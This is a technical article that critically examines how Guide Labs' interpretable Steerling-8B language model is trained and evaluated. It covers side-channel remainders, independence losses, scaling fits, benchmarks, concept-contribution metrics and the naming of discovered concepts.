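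Two losses pull in opposite directions. The detection loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and it improves the classifier. The negative entropy loss changes the unlabelled layer so that the classifier's answer becomes as uncertain as possible:

L(entropy) = p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the classifier's probabilities for the concepts. With four news topics, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give −0.94, and four equal probabilities give −1.39, the lowest possible value. As the classifier finds new traces of the topic, the layer learns to remove them. The full objective adds these two losses to the concept loss, the text-prediction loss and the penalty on the named concepts' weights. After training, the developers discard the classifier.

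Sun and colleagues tested whether this made the named concepts affect the model's output. They set one concept's activation to 100 and the others to zero, then had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt. Another classifier judged whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The table gives the share of texts that did.

| Training text | Classes | With the adversarial losses | Without them |
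|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| News (AGNews) | 4 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 0.76 | 0.21 |

Sun and colleagues describe the results without the adversarial losses as close to random. The description fits film reviews, where chance is 0.5, but not news or encyclopedia entries, where chance is 0.25 and 0.07. The named concepts had some influence in those models, and the adversarial losses greatly increased it.

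By contrast, the losses barely changed concept detection accuracy, which for news was 94.4% with them and 94.2% without. A developer who checked only whether the "sport" activation was high for sports news would have thought the two models equally good.

The perplexity of the generated text rose by less than 3 points on three of the datasets. For film reviews it nearly doubled, from 59 to 116, while an ordinary fine-tuned model scored 85. Sun and colleagues consider such differences minor because incoherent text scores around 500.

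They also built a chatbot with four named concepts: harmless request, harmful request, harmless reply and toxic reply. It recognised harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and changing the reply concepts had the intended effect 91% of the time.

These are the best results for any of the methods against overlap, because they show a change in what the model writes and not only in a training loss. But they come from models with 2 to 14 concepts and one label per text. The classifier is linear, so it would miss the relationship between 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, 0, 1, just as Guide Labs' loss does. A chunk in Steerling-8B can have 15 labels at once, so equal probabilities for all concepts would be the wrong target, and each concept would need its own yes-or-no prediction. It would be even harder to remove concepts from Steerling-8B's remainder this way, because the remainder is the result of a subtraction.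 Removing "investing" from it means changing the concepts or the hidden state, whereas Sun and colleagues' unlabelled layer has its own parameters, which training can adjust directly.

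## Penalising the unexplained remainder, and what it costs

Removing the named topics from the unlabelled remainder of a model does not limit how much the model relies on that remainder. For example, a remainder that contains no information about "investing" could still supply nearly all of the logit for "diversify".

In Steerling-8B, the text-prediction loss does not discourage this, because the remainder offsets any change in the concepts. If the embedding of "investing" moves from (2, 0) to (2.1, 0) while its activation is 0.9, the named part grows by 0.09, the remainder shrinks by 0.09, and every logit stays the same. The text-prediction loss therefore provides no signal for changing the embedding, and neither does the concept loss, which depends only on activations. (Teacher forcing, which substitutes labels for activations, provides a signal only if the software keeps the old remainder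 after the substitution.) With no other term in the objective, the embeddings could stay close to their random starting values while the predictions came from the remainder.

Other models with a side-channel have the same weakness. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give the example of a classifier whose side-channel is a single number that already encodes the answer. The last layer is a weighted sum, so anyone can read its weights, but they show only that the answer depends on an unnamed number. Debot and Marra call this classifier functionally interpretable because its last step is simple, but it is not representation interpretable, since that step's input has no human meaning.

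### Training discovered concepts on what is left over

Guide Labs' reconstruction loss subtracts the labelled concepts from the hidden state and trains the discovered concepts to match the rest:

L(reconstruction) = average of ‖û − (h − k̂(true))‖²

Here k̂(true) is the named sum computed from the labels, ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and the average runs over the masked positions.

In the earlier example, *h* is (3, 1) and the embedding of "investing" is (2, 0). If the passage has the label "investing", the target for the discovered concepts is (1, 1). They supply (0, 0.5), so the loss is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. Suppose training brings them to exactly (1, 1). For a token with weights (1, 1), the logit then divides differently:

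| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Investing" | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Discovered concept | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Remainder | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Logit | 4 | 4 |

The concepts now account for 3.8 of the 4, up from 2.3, but the unnamed part is 2.2 in both columns. The loss has moved content from the remainder into a discovered concept, and a reader who sees "discovered concept: 2.0" knows little more than before about why the model produced the word.

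This loss also cannot enlarge the named share, because Madsen and colleagues let it update only the discovered concepts. If Atlas had assigned no labels, the target would be the whole hidden state, and a good enough set of discovered concepts could reproduce it and leave a remainder of zero. Naming is a separate, later step. Incremental residual concept bottleneck models, a 2024 design that *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) summarises, include naming in the method. They add directions for the missing information and then try to match these with further human-readable concepts.

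Madsen and colleagues state that the remainder is zero once the discovered concepts match their target. This holds only if the named activations also equal the labels. The target uses labels, but the finished model uses activations, so a perfect match leaves

ε = k̂(true) − k̂

In the table, this is the 0.2 that remains because the activation of "investing" is 0.9 instead of 1. The gap can be much larger because labels apply to whole chunks, and the concept loss is low even if "investing" is active at only one token out of 150. If the label counts as 1 at all 150 tokens, the discovered concepts learn to leave out the full embedding of "investing" at every token, so the remainder has to include it at the other 149.

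The loss also measures errors in the hidden state, whereas an explanation is about logits. For a token with weights (1, 1), remainders of (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same squared size, but the first adds 0 to the token's logit and the second adds 1. Reducing the loss will usually reduce the remainder's effect on logits, but doesn't guarantee this for any particular word.

### Dropping the remainder at random

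Dropout sets part of a network to zero at random during training, so that the rest learns to manage without it. If the software drops the whole remainder with probability *p*, the average text-prediction loss is

(1 − p) × L(with remainder) + p × L(without remainder)

Suppose the two losses are 2 and 4. With *p* at 0.1, their weighted average is 2.2, and reducing the second loss by 1 lowers the average by 0.1. With *p* at 0.3, the same reduction lowers the average by 0.3.

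When dropout removes the remainder, the output head receives k̂ + û, which depends on the embeddings. The text-prediction loss can then train the embedding of a named concept such as "investing" to favour suitable words, which reconstruction cannot do.

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B with a rate of 0.1 for the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 0.3 for the last 150 billion. Their small trial models and scaling experiments all used 0.3, so most of Steerling-8B's training used a lower rate than the experiments that informed its design. They reported no trials that varied the rate. The concepts' measured share of the output rose slightly in the last stage, but several other settings changed at the same time.

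The technical report gives only the dropout rate for the remainder. If this is ordinary dropout, which zeroes individual entries, a rate of 0.1 would remove about 410 of the remainder's 4,096 entries at each position, and the output head would never have to work from the concepts alone. Steerling-8B's configuration also applies dropout of 0.1 to the named part, which counteracts the dropout on the remainder by training the model to work without its named concepts.

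*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains an image classifier while dropping its entire side-channel with probability *p*. Users can also switch the side-channel off after training to get a prediction from the concepts alone. In this classifier, the side-channel mainly helped with classes that the concepts could not predict. A larger side-channel can improve accuracy, but predictions then depend less on the concepts.

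Dropout trains the concepts to work well without the remainder, but it does not penalise the model for relying on the remainder when it is present.

### How often the side-channel changes the answer

Debot and Marra directly penalise a model's reliance on its side-channel. They describe models with a side-channel as three functions: one computes the concepts *c* from the input, one computes the side-channel *z*, and one computes the answer from *c* and *z*. The side-channel can be an embedding or a single number, or it can select learned logic rules for each input.

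Such a model can run in two modes. Default mode uses the side-channel computed from the input. Bottleneck mode replaces the side-channel with a constant, such as its average over the training data, so any difference between the model's answers to two inputs must come from their concepts.

Suppose the bank's program adds a side-channel to its score and issues a warning when the total is above zero. For the message about a single stock, the concepts give 2.9 and the side-channel gives −4, so the total is −1.1 and the program issues no warning. Bottleneck mode replaces the side-channel's value with its average over all messages. If that average is −1, the total becomes 1.9 and the program issues a warning. The two modes give different results for this message, so its side-channel value determined the outcome.

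The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two modes agree:

SIS = (number of inputs with the same answer in both modes) / (number of inputs)

At 100%, the side-channel never changes an answer. Debot and Marra contrast this measure with a completeness score from Havasi and colleagues, which estimates how much of the information relevant to the answer the concepts contain. If a side-channel repeats that information in an unreadable form, completeness can be perfect even though the output layer ignores the concepts. A side-channel made independent of the concepts, as in the previous section, can still carry unrelated information that decides the answer.

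A test set gives only an estimate of the score for new inputs. To bound the error, Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which for *n* independent test cases gives

P(error ≥ e) ≤ 2 × exp(−2ne²)

The paper gives an example in which a score of 60% on 1,000 cases has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, which is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives e = √(ln 40 / 2,000) = 0.043, so the interval should run from about 55.7% to 64.3%. For an error of 2 points, the right-hand side is 0.90, which guarantees almost nothing. An interval of ±2 points would require about 4,600 cases. The mistake does not affect the experiments, but anyone who copies the example will overstate how precisely they know a model's score.

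The two modes also give a training penalty:

L = L(task) + αL(concept) + β × D(default prediction, bottleneck prediction)

*D* measures how far apart the two predictions are. If the probability of a warning is 0.9 in default mode and 0.4 in bottleneck mode, the total variation distance, a common measure, is 0.5. Training can lower this penalty by improving the prediction from the concepts or by reducing how much the side-channel changes the prediction. Raising β therefore makes the model rely more on the concepts, even where this lowers accuracy. During this training, a learned constant usually replaces the average side-channel value.

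### When the concepts are sufficient but the sum is too simple

A model may need a side-channel even when its concepts contain everything relevant to the answer. Debot and Marra illustrate this with XOR, a rule that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. For example, the bank might want a warning for messages about only investing or only retirement, but send messages about both to an adviser. The two concepts fully determine the right decision.

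A weighted sum of the concepts "investing" and "retirement" cannot produce a warning for messages about exactly one of them. Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the constant *t*, with a warning when the total is above zero. Sending no warning for messages about neither topic requires *t* < 0. Sending one for messages about a single topic requires *a* + *t* > 0 and *b* + *t* > 0. Adding these gives *a* + *b* + 2*t* > 0, and since *t* is negative, *a* + *b* + *t* is also above zero. The program would therefore also send a warning for messages about both topics. The side-channel can fix this by supplying two new values, "investing but not retirement" and "retirement but not investing", which a weighted sum can combine. But the user sees these values only as unnamed numbers.

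Steerling-8B's logits are also sums over concepts, and a word like "gamble" in the earlier joke about casinos may depend on a combination of topic and tone that no single named concept represents. Penalising the remainder can move that combination into a discovered concept. It can make the named concepts alone express the combination only if their activations start to depend on each other in ways their names do not describe.

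### Results for the penalty

Debot and Marra tested five kinds of model on two image tasks. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labelled attributes such as blond hair. The models had to predict whether a person was labelled male, young or attractive from the other attributes, which do not fully determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, the models had to add two handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits, which fully determine the answer, but the rule for combining them is not a simple weighted sum over digit labels.

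Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the addition task, where a model with a neural network after the concepts does not need a side-channel. They used the side-channel because training did not penalise its use. With the penalty, these more flexible models reached high accuracy on addition while hardly relying on the side-channel.

Models with a linear or similarly simple last step ran into the XOR problem. On addition, they were very accurate when they depended entirely on the side-channel and very inaccurate when they were independent of it. A model that applies learned logic rules should have been able to do better, but it didn't until Debot and Marra gave it rules taken from decision trees. It was then almost perfectly accurate and almost completely independent of the side-channel.

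On CelebA, the penalty lowered one linear model's accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. Without the penalty, many of the model's largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel values, while with it, concepts such as gray hair had the large weights. The penalty also made models respond more when someone corrected their concepts.

Side-channel dropout also raised the score, but only as far as it could without reducing accuracy. This fits how the two methods differ, since dropout leaves the model free to use the side-channel when it is present. Training a predictor on concepts alone and then letting the side-channel correct it helped only slightly.

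Debot and Marra test image classifiers with short lists of concepts and leave language for later work. They count anything without human supervision as part of the side-channel, including unsupervised concepts. Guide Labs, by contrast, puts pressure on the remainder and treats a move into discovered concepts as success. Under Debot and Marra's definition, Steerling-8B's bottleneck mode would hold both the remainder and the discovered concepts constant, so only the named concepts would vary. Since the weights are released, one could run this test by comparing the most likely token with and without the constant values over a large sample of text.

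### Removing the remainder before and after training

Guide Labs has reported two experiments without a remainder, with apparently conflicting results.

In the first, Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters whose output head received only k̂ + û, and compared it with one that kept the remainder. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings for a passage, accuracy was about 0.31 without the remainder and 0.36 with it. Guessing gives 0.25, so removing the remainder lost nearly half of the gain over guessing. The model without the remainder also had a higher text-prediction loss throughout training.

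In the second, Guide Labs removed the remainder from the finished Steerling-8B and ran several benchmarks. The company describes the effect as small and takes this as a sign that the model relies mostly on its concepts.

| | Trained without a remainder | Remainder removed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Model | About 1.5 billion parameters | Steerling-8B |
| What the output head had in training | Concept sums only | Concept sums and a remainder with dropout |
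| Reported effect | HellaSwag from about 0.36 to 0.31, and worse text prediction | Small on several benchmarks |
| What it tests | Whether a model learns as well without the remainder | Whether a finished model needs it for these tasks |

Both results can be true, because the remainder may have been essential for learning but dispensable afterwards. In the second experiment, the remainder was available throughout training and let the text-prediction loss shape the hidden state directly, as in an ordinary language model. The discovered concepts then learned to copy that hidden state. By the end, the copy could be good enough for the output head to work without the remainder, particularly since dropout had trained the head to handle missing parts.

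The first experiment may overstate how much removing the remainder hurts performance. In its default settings, the discovered concepts' embeddings are mixtures of only 256 shared lists, while the model's full hidden state has 2,304 numbers. When the labels supply the named sum, that sum is the same at every token of a chunk. If the discovered head makes its own prediction in such a pass, everything that distinguishes one token from the next has to fit into those mixtures. A run without a remainder but with a full table of embeddings would show how much of the damage came from the smaller table. The settings also list the gradient to the discovered concepts as blocked. If that applied here, the text-prediction loss could train the body of the network only through the named activations or in teacher-forced passes.

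The second experiment is more likely to understate the remainder's role. A multiple-choice benchmark compares a few given answers, and their ranking can stay the same despite changes to the logits that would degrade generated text. Accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. If removing the remainder turned 10% of the answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same, but the answers with and without the remainder would agree on at most 80% of the questions. The Sidechannel Independence Score would detect this, as would comparing the text-prediction loss, which covers every token, with and without the remainder.

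Even a negligible effect would not show how much the named concepts contribute, because the discovered concepts were still in place. It would be reasonable evidence only that dropout and reconstruction made the remainder less necessary at the output.

### How large the concept module is

Keeping the remainder avoids the worst loss of capability, but the concept module still takes up parameters and computation. Madsen and colleagues used the same library of 33,732 named concepts for every model, however small:

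| Parameters without the module | Parameters with it | Module's share |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 82.8 million | 89% |
| 86.5 million | 190.5 million | 55% |
| 401 million | 540 million | 26% |
| 1.51 billion | 1.72 billion | 12% |
| 5.69 billion | 6.01 billion | 5% |

The concept tables' share of the network is about 4% in Steerling-8B. This share falls as models get larger because the tables grow in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the rest of the network grows with the square of that length and with the number of layers.

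The module's share of computation also falls as models grow. By Madsen and colleagues' formula, the module takes roughly two thirds of the computation per token in the smallest model and about 3% in Steerling-8B. They expect its share of parameters to drop below 1% in the largest models. That assumes the library stays the same size. A more capable model may well need more concepts to explain what it does, and doubling the library would roughly double the module's parameters and computation.

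### Scaling with and without concepts

To find out whether the concept module holds models back as they grow, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models with and without it. They fixed a budget of computation, trained four to six sizes of model within that budget, and found the size with the lowest text-prediction loss. After repeating this at four budgets for each family, they fitted two power laws:

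best size ∝ C^a,  lowest loss ∝ C^b

*C* is the amount of computation. A separate fit estimated the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

| Family | Size exponent a | Loss exponent b | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.528 | −0.060 | 1.857 |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 0.621 | −0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | 0.632 | −0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.503 | −0.072 | 1.942 |

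The effect of a fixed difference between exponents grows with scale, although Madsen and colleagues conclude that concepts shift the exponents by a "small, fixed" offset and that the disadvantage does not grow. Over a thousandfold increase in computation, the change from 0.528 to 0.621 nearly doubles the recommended model size relative to the ordinary family. In the diffusion family, the change from 0.632 to 0.503 cuts it by more than half.

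These two changes go in opposite directions, which is itself a reason for caution. The size exponent for diffusion with concepts is also uncertain, because the text of an appendix gives it as 0.686, while the accompanying table and the main results give 0.503. If 0.686 is correct, the module raises the exponent in both families.

The other two columns look too good. Taken literally, they imply that models with concepts improve faster than ordinary ones and will eventually predict text better. It is hard to see why they would, since with the remainder in place, the finished model's output head receives the same kind of hidden state as before.

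A better explanation is that the fixed library raises the loss of small models a lot and of large ones hardly at all. A model with concepts therefore catches up with ordinary models as it grows, which appears in the fit as faster improvement. Suppose an ordinary family has losses of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.24 at three budgets, each ten times the last, and the module raises them by 10%, 4% and 1%. The losses with concepts are then 4.40, 3.74 and 3.27, which are worse at every budget but fall more steeply. A straight line fitted to them on logarithmic axes would give a loss of 2.8 at the next budget, against 2.9 for the ordinary family.

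The floors can drop for a similar reason. If losses are still falling quickly at the largest budget, the data don't show where they will level off, and the fit may put the floor too low. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the library steepens the loss exponent, but they treat the floors as comparable within each pair because both members use the same estimate of loss. Using the same estimate removes one source of error, but the fit may still put the floor too low.

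A more useful figure would be the extra computation that a model with concepts needs to match an ordinary one. In the earlier article, Ismail and colleagues come closer to measuring this by training models of three sizes in each family, with and without the module, on the same data. The learning curves for average accuracy on five benchmarks almost overlapped, and the module imposed a modest, constant penalty at a given amount of computation. This is good evidence that the penalty is small at those sizes. But the article describes a design without a remainder, for which the later trial found a large penalty. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the models differed in some other way, such as the size of the table for discovered concepts.

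In the later scaling experiments, every model with concepts kept its remainder, so we should expect these models to lose little performance. The reconstruction and independence losses do not alter the body of the network, and most of the time the output head can still use the full hidden state. Interference comes mainly from the concept loss, dropout and teacher forcing. The scaling results therefore show how much performance is lost by adding an explanation alongside the ordinary computation, not by making the model predict from its concepts alone.

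The budgets also cover a narrower range than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues suggest. They span a factor of 17 for the ordinary families, 31 for the families with concepts, and about 50 for all four together. The range reaches a factor of thousands only when Steerling-8B is included, and that model has no ordinary counterpart.

Steerling-8B was a demanding test of prediction because its training took about 250 times as much computation as that of the largest model in the fit. The formula with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61, while a straight-line extrapolation predicted 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72. The formula's forecast is impressive over such a distance, though the model did slightly worse than predicted. The result shows that smaller models can be used to plan a large model with concepts. It does not show how much the concepts raised the loss, because there was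 no ordinary model of the same size for comparison.

### Benchmarks against other models

For Steerling-8B itself, the available comparison is with base models from other developers. Madsen and colleagues averaged accuracy on seven tests of common sense, general knowledge, science and mathematics:

| Model | Average | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
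| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

The other six models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. Madsen and colleagues state that all six used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training as Steerling-8B, but also describe the models that Steerling-8B beats as trained on comparable budgets.

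Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek depends on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 44.4% against their 13.1% and 17.4%. It had scored only 14.0% before the last stage of training, and the most likely reason for the increase is that this stage used a data mixture with far more mathematics. On the other six tests combined, it is slightly behind both models (last column).

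These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concept module, because the models also differ in their training data and in how thoroughly their developers prepared them for mathematics. All the models compared with Steerling-8B, except LLaDA, write from left to right. Steerling-8B also lost some general knowledge because its masking schedule was too aggressive, and the last training stage had to repair the loss. Measuring the module's effect directly would require training the same diffusion model on the same text without concepts. Pretraining Steerling-8B took 320 A100 GPUs about three weeks, and the second model would need roughly the same amount of computation.

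## Measuring how much of an output the concepts explain

Benchmark scores show how well Steerling-8B predicts text, and they would be the same if every concept had the wrong name. In its technical report, Guide Labs therefore uses four other measures to evaluate the concepts:

| Measure | What it compares | Better | After pretraining | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | The model's concept probabilities with the annotator's labels | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
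| Independence loss | What the named and discovered concepts add to the hidden state | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Concept contribution | The concepts' part of a logit with the remainder's part | Higher, up to 1 | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Name alignment | A concept's name with the tokens it favours | Higher, up to 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 |

The first three use text held out from training. The fourth needs only the model's weights and a language model as judge.

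### Concept contribution

Concept contribution comes closest to measuring how much of an output the concepts explain. Let *n*, *d* and *r* be the amounts that the named concepts, the discovered concepts and the remainder add to a token's logit. The score for that token is

contribution = (|n| + |d|) / (|n| + |d| + |r|)

The bars denote absolute values, and the published figure is an average over many predictions. In the first breakdown of "diversify", the named concepts added 3.7, the discovered ones 0.9 and the remainder 0.4, so the score is 4.6/5, or 0.92. When Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, it reported an average of over 84% and concluded that the model was not just using the remainder to make its predictions.

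Taking absolute values keeps the score between 0 and 1, but contributions then count even when they cancel. Suppose the named concepts add 10 to a logit, the discovered concepts subtract 10 and the remainder adds 1. The score is 20/21, or about 0.95, even though the logit is 1, the same as the remainder's contribution.

Because of cancellation, even meaningless concepts can get a fairly high score. The remainder *r* is the logit minus *n* and *d*. If the concept embeddings are so large that the logit is tiny by comparison, *r* is close to −(n + d), which has absolute value at most |n| + |d|. The score is then at least about 0.5, whatever the embeddings represent. If *n* and *d* are also independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, the average score is 0.61.

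During pretraining, Steerling-8B's score dipped slightly and then climbed from 0.62 to 0.85. The similarity between 0.62 and 0.61 may be a coincidence, but the final score of 0.876 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Guide Labs could get a baseline by shuffling the embeddings among the concepts, recomputing the remainder and remeasuring the score.

The score also counts amounts that a concept adds equally to every token's logit, although these leave the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "diversify" and "wait". The named concepts add 3 to both logits, the discovered ones add 5 to both, and the remainder adds 1 to "diversify" and −1 to "wait". Both tokens score 8/9, or 0.89, but the model's preference for "diversify" comes entirely from the remainder. Subtracting each part's average over the vocabulary before removing the minus signs corrects this, and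 the concepts would then score 0.

Steerling-8B is probably not as bad as these constructed cases, since removing its remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the contribution score alone cannot rule out such cases. The Sidechannel Independence Score, which measures how often a side-channel changes the model's answer, has neither problem.

The score pools named and discovered concepts, which is a more serious limitation for readers of an explanation. With a score of 0.876, the named concepts could supply nearly all of the concept part or almost none of it. Guide Labs does not report separate averages in its technical report or its posts. Its documentation includes a plot that splits individual tokens' logits three ways, but the text gives no figures for the shares. One of the example notebooks computes the same split, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could average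 it over a large sample of text.

The only published evidence of how much the discovered concepts contribute is indirect. In a trial where they had a smaller embedding table, the score fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. The named concepts kept their full table, so the discovered ones probably supply a good part of the total.

Averaging over predictions can also be misleading, because much of any text is punctuation, line breaks and words like "the" and "of". Discovered concepts for grammar and layout could explain these well and produce a high average, even if the model's remainder determined most of the words that carry the meaning. Reporting the score separately for nouns, verbs and function words would reveal this.

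The concepts' share rose from 0.851 to 0.876 in the last training stage, even though that stage limited the number of concepts at each position, which shifts the omitted ones into the remainder. The rise is therefore more encouraging than its size suggests. A perfect score, however, is easy to get. The trial model without a remainder scored 1.0, but Guide Labs points out that this was true by construction and did not indicate a better decomposition.

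### Concept loss and detection

The concept loss of 0.002 must be an average over the 33,732 named concepts, and a predictor that ignores the text can achieve a similar loss.

If chunks have *m* labels on average, the simplest such predictor gives every concept the probability p = m/33,732. Its average loss is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With ten labels per chunk, this comes to 0.0027. The real number of labels seems to be slightly lower. When Guide Labs tested its annotator, the judge rated 4.93 million labels on about 597,000 chunks, or 8.3 per chunk, which gives a loss of 0.0023. (Those chunks came from a sample enriched with rare concepts, so ordinary text may have a different number.)

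A predictor that does not read the text can still lower its loss by using how common each concept is. Suppose 1% of the concepts receive half of all the labels. A predictor that assigns each concept its true frequency as a probability then has a loss of 0.0019. Steerling-8B's published loss of 0.002 is rounded, so the actual value could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0025. The published loss therefore does not show that the model detects concepts any better than predicting from frequencies alone. More decimal places and a baseline computed from the actual labels would show whether it does.

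Better evidence of detection comes from the release announcement, in which Guide Labs reported an AUC of 96.2% for named concepts on held-out text. AUC is the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives. For the concept "investing", it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen passage with that label than to one without it. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

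The strength of this result depends on how Guide Labs combined results across concepts, which the announcement doesn't explain. If it computed an AUC for each concept and averaged them, a table of concept frequencies would get 50%, and 96.2% would be impressive. If it pooled all pairs of passages and concepts, the same table would do better because it ranks common concepts above rare ones. It would get about 75% in the example where 1% of the concepts receive half of the labels.

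A high AUC can also coexist with many false positives when a concept is rare. At 8.3 labels per chunk, the average concept applies to about 25 chunks in 100,000. With an AUC of 96.2%, about 3,800 unlabelled chunks in that 100,000 would on average rank above a labelled one. Some of these will be about the concept, since the annotator misses some cases. Most labelled chunks may also rank near the top, with a few ranked far down raising the average. Steerling-8B's explanations draw on at most 32 named concepts per position, so it would be more useful to measure how often the labelled concepts are among those 32.

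Both the loss and the AUC compare the model with the annotator, so a model that copies the annotator's omissions gets better scores than one that corrects them.

### Independence loss and the probing gap

The independence loss measures linear relationships between the named sum k̂ and the discovered sum û. Its value of 1.546 is hard to interpret because the scale depends on how much the two sums vary.

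Even if the sums are unrelated, a finite sample contains some chance correlation. For independently sampled positions, the expected loss of unrelated sums is the average variance of the entries of k̂ multiplied by that of the entries of û. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) If both average variances are 1, the expected loss is 1. If both are about 1.24, it is 1.54, almost exactly Steerling-8B's value of 1.546. Guide Labs doesn't report the variances, so readers cannot tell how much of Steerling-8B's loss reflects overlap.

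The same calculation casts doubt on the low values from earlier in training. The loss can be near zero only if at least one of the two sums hardly varies between positions. The near-zero values in the first two thirds of pretraining may therefore mean that one group of concepts had little effect, and some of the later rise may come from larger sums rather than more overlap.

The loss is also hard to compare between models of different sizes. Suppose û is an exact copy of k̂, and the entries of k̂ have variance 1 and are unrelated to one another. In a sample of 10,001 positions, the expected loss is 11 if the hidden state has 1,000 numbers, but only 3.5 if it has 4,000. The larger model gets a much lower loss even though û duplicates k̂ completely in both cases. Dividing by the variation within each group would give a measure from 0 to 1 that is easy to interpret.

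Values from the company's earlier article are not comparable with these because Ismail and colleagues defined the loss there without dividing by the square of the hidden state's length. They also divided by (B − 1)² instead of B − 1.

Ismail and colleagues also measured the probing gap. They trained one probe to detect a concept from the concept representations and another to detect it from the "residual" representations, then subtracted the second AUC from the first. ("Residual" probably refers to the discovered concepts, since the design has no separate remainder and trains these concepts to match what the named ones leave over.) A positive gap means the concept is easier to detect from the concept representations. They report that this advantage holds as models grow, but give no values in the text.

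A positive gap is unsurprising, because the concept loss trains the named activations to carry this information. The gap also doesn't show that the other part lacks the information. If the probe AUCs are 0.95 for the named activations and 0.80 for the other part, the gap is 0.15, but a probe can still detect "investing" fairly well from the part that is supposed to contain something else. The other part's AUC alone would be more informative than the gap.

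### Name alignment

For name alignment, a language model rates how well a concept's name and one-sentence description match the tokens that the concept's embedding promotes most. A 5 means that most tokens relate directly to the concept, a 4 allows minor noise, and a 3 means "some relevant tokens but also significant off-topic items". The reported score is the mean rating for a random sample of concepts.

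Steerling-8B's mean score of 3.77 therefore corresponds to a typical concept whose tokens mostly fit, with some noise. But the mean would also be 3.77 if 69% of the concepts scored 5 and 31% scored 1, in which case nearly a third of the names would be useless. Guide Labs does not give the distribution of scores for the finished model.

The judge is again Mistral-Small-3.1, which also wrote the names. Its instructions are to count abbreviations, parts of words and loosely related terms as relevant. This is sensible for a vocabulary made of word fragments, but it also makes high ratings easier to get. People approved most of the names in Guide Labs' human study, but they saw words from labelled passages, not the tokens that the model's embeddings favour. A useful control would give the judge each token list with the name of a similar concept, as the human study did.

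No pretraining loss directly supervises name alignment, so for the pretrained model this measure is more persuasive than the two measures that are also training losses. The express loss, added in the last stage, does supervise name alignment directly, but the rating barely changed, so the new loss did not inflate it much.

This test is a poor fit for some concepts. For example, a cautious tone depends on how a writer combines ordinary words, so the concept's embedding may work well without favouring any words a judge would recognise as cautious.

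The December 2025 article measured the embeddings differently, using token control, the share of probability that a concept places on its ten most favoured tokens. This measures how focused a concept's influence is, but not whether the tokens fit the concept's name. A concept named "investing" could score as high by favouring ten words about football as by favouring ten words about shares.

### Naming the discovered concepts

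Guide Labs uses the same list of favoured tokens to name the discovered concepts, labelling a concept if its tokens have a recognisable theme. In February 2026, it published 50 examples, each with a name and about 18 tokens. In some, the tokens fit the theme very closely. One concept favours "you", "vous", "usted", "Sie" and "thou", along with the Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese equivalents. Another favours "-year", "-week", "-minute" and "-mile", which form compounds like "three-year plan".

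Other names are less secure:

| Name given | Some of the favoured tokens | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Month Names | All twelve months, then "Nikon", "Rated", "Modified", "Original", "Date" | The concept may represent the details that websites attach to photographs |
| Transactional Action Verbs | "buys", "sells", "eats", "teaches", "uploads" | "Third-person singular verbs" fits the whole list better |
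| Negation Meets Commerce | "hasn", "wasn", "supermarket", "affordable", "delicious" | The list has two unrelated themes |
| Question + Difficulty | "?", "Murder", "tricky", "heartbreaking", "Looks" | The link between the tokens is a guess |

For the third, Guide Labs suggests phrases like "isn't it wonderful". That is possible, but looking at the passages where the concept is active would be a better way to find out. The published method uses only the concept's embedding, which determines how the concept affects the output, and ignores its activation, which determines when it does.

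Names obtained this way also make explanations somewhat circular. Guide Labs calls one concept "Modal Verbs of Possibility" because it favours "can", "could" and "should". If the model writes "should" and this concept contributes a lot, the explanation amounts to "the model wrote a modal verb because it favoured modal verbs". The name is almost certain to fit, since it describes the words that the concept makes more likely. A good match is informative for "Investing", because that concept was named before training, from passages about investing, and its embedding could have turned out to favour the wrong words.

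The examples also overlap. The token "However" is listed under six of the 50 concepts, including "Formal Discourse Transitions", "Narrative Sequence Transitions" and "Emotional Discourse Starters". When the model writes "However", its explanation could be split among all six. The token lists only partly support the differences in meaning that the names suggest.

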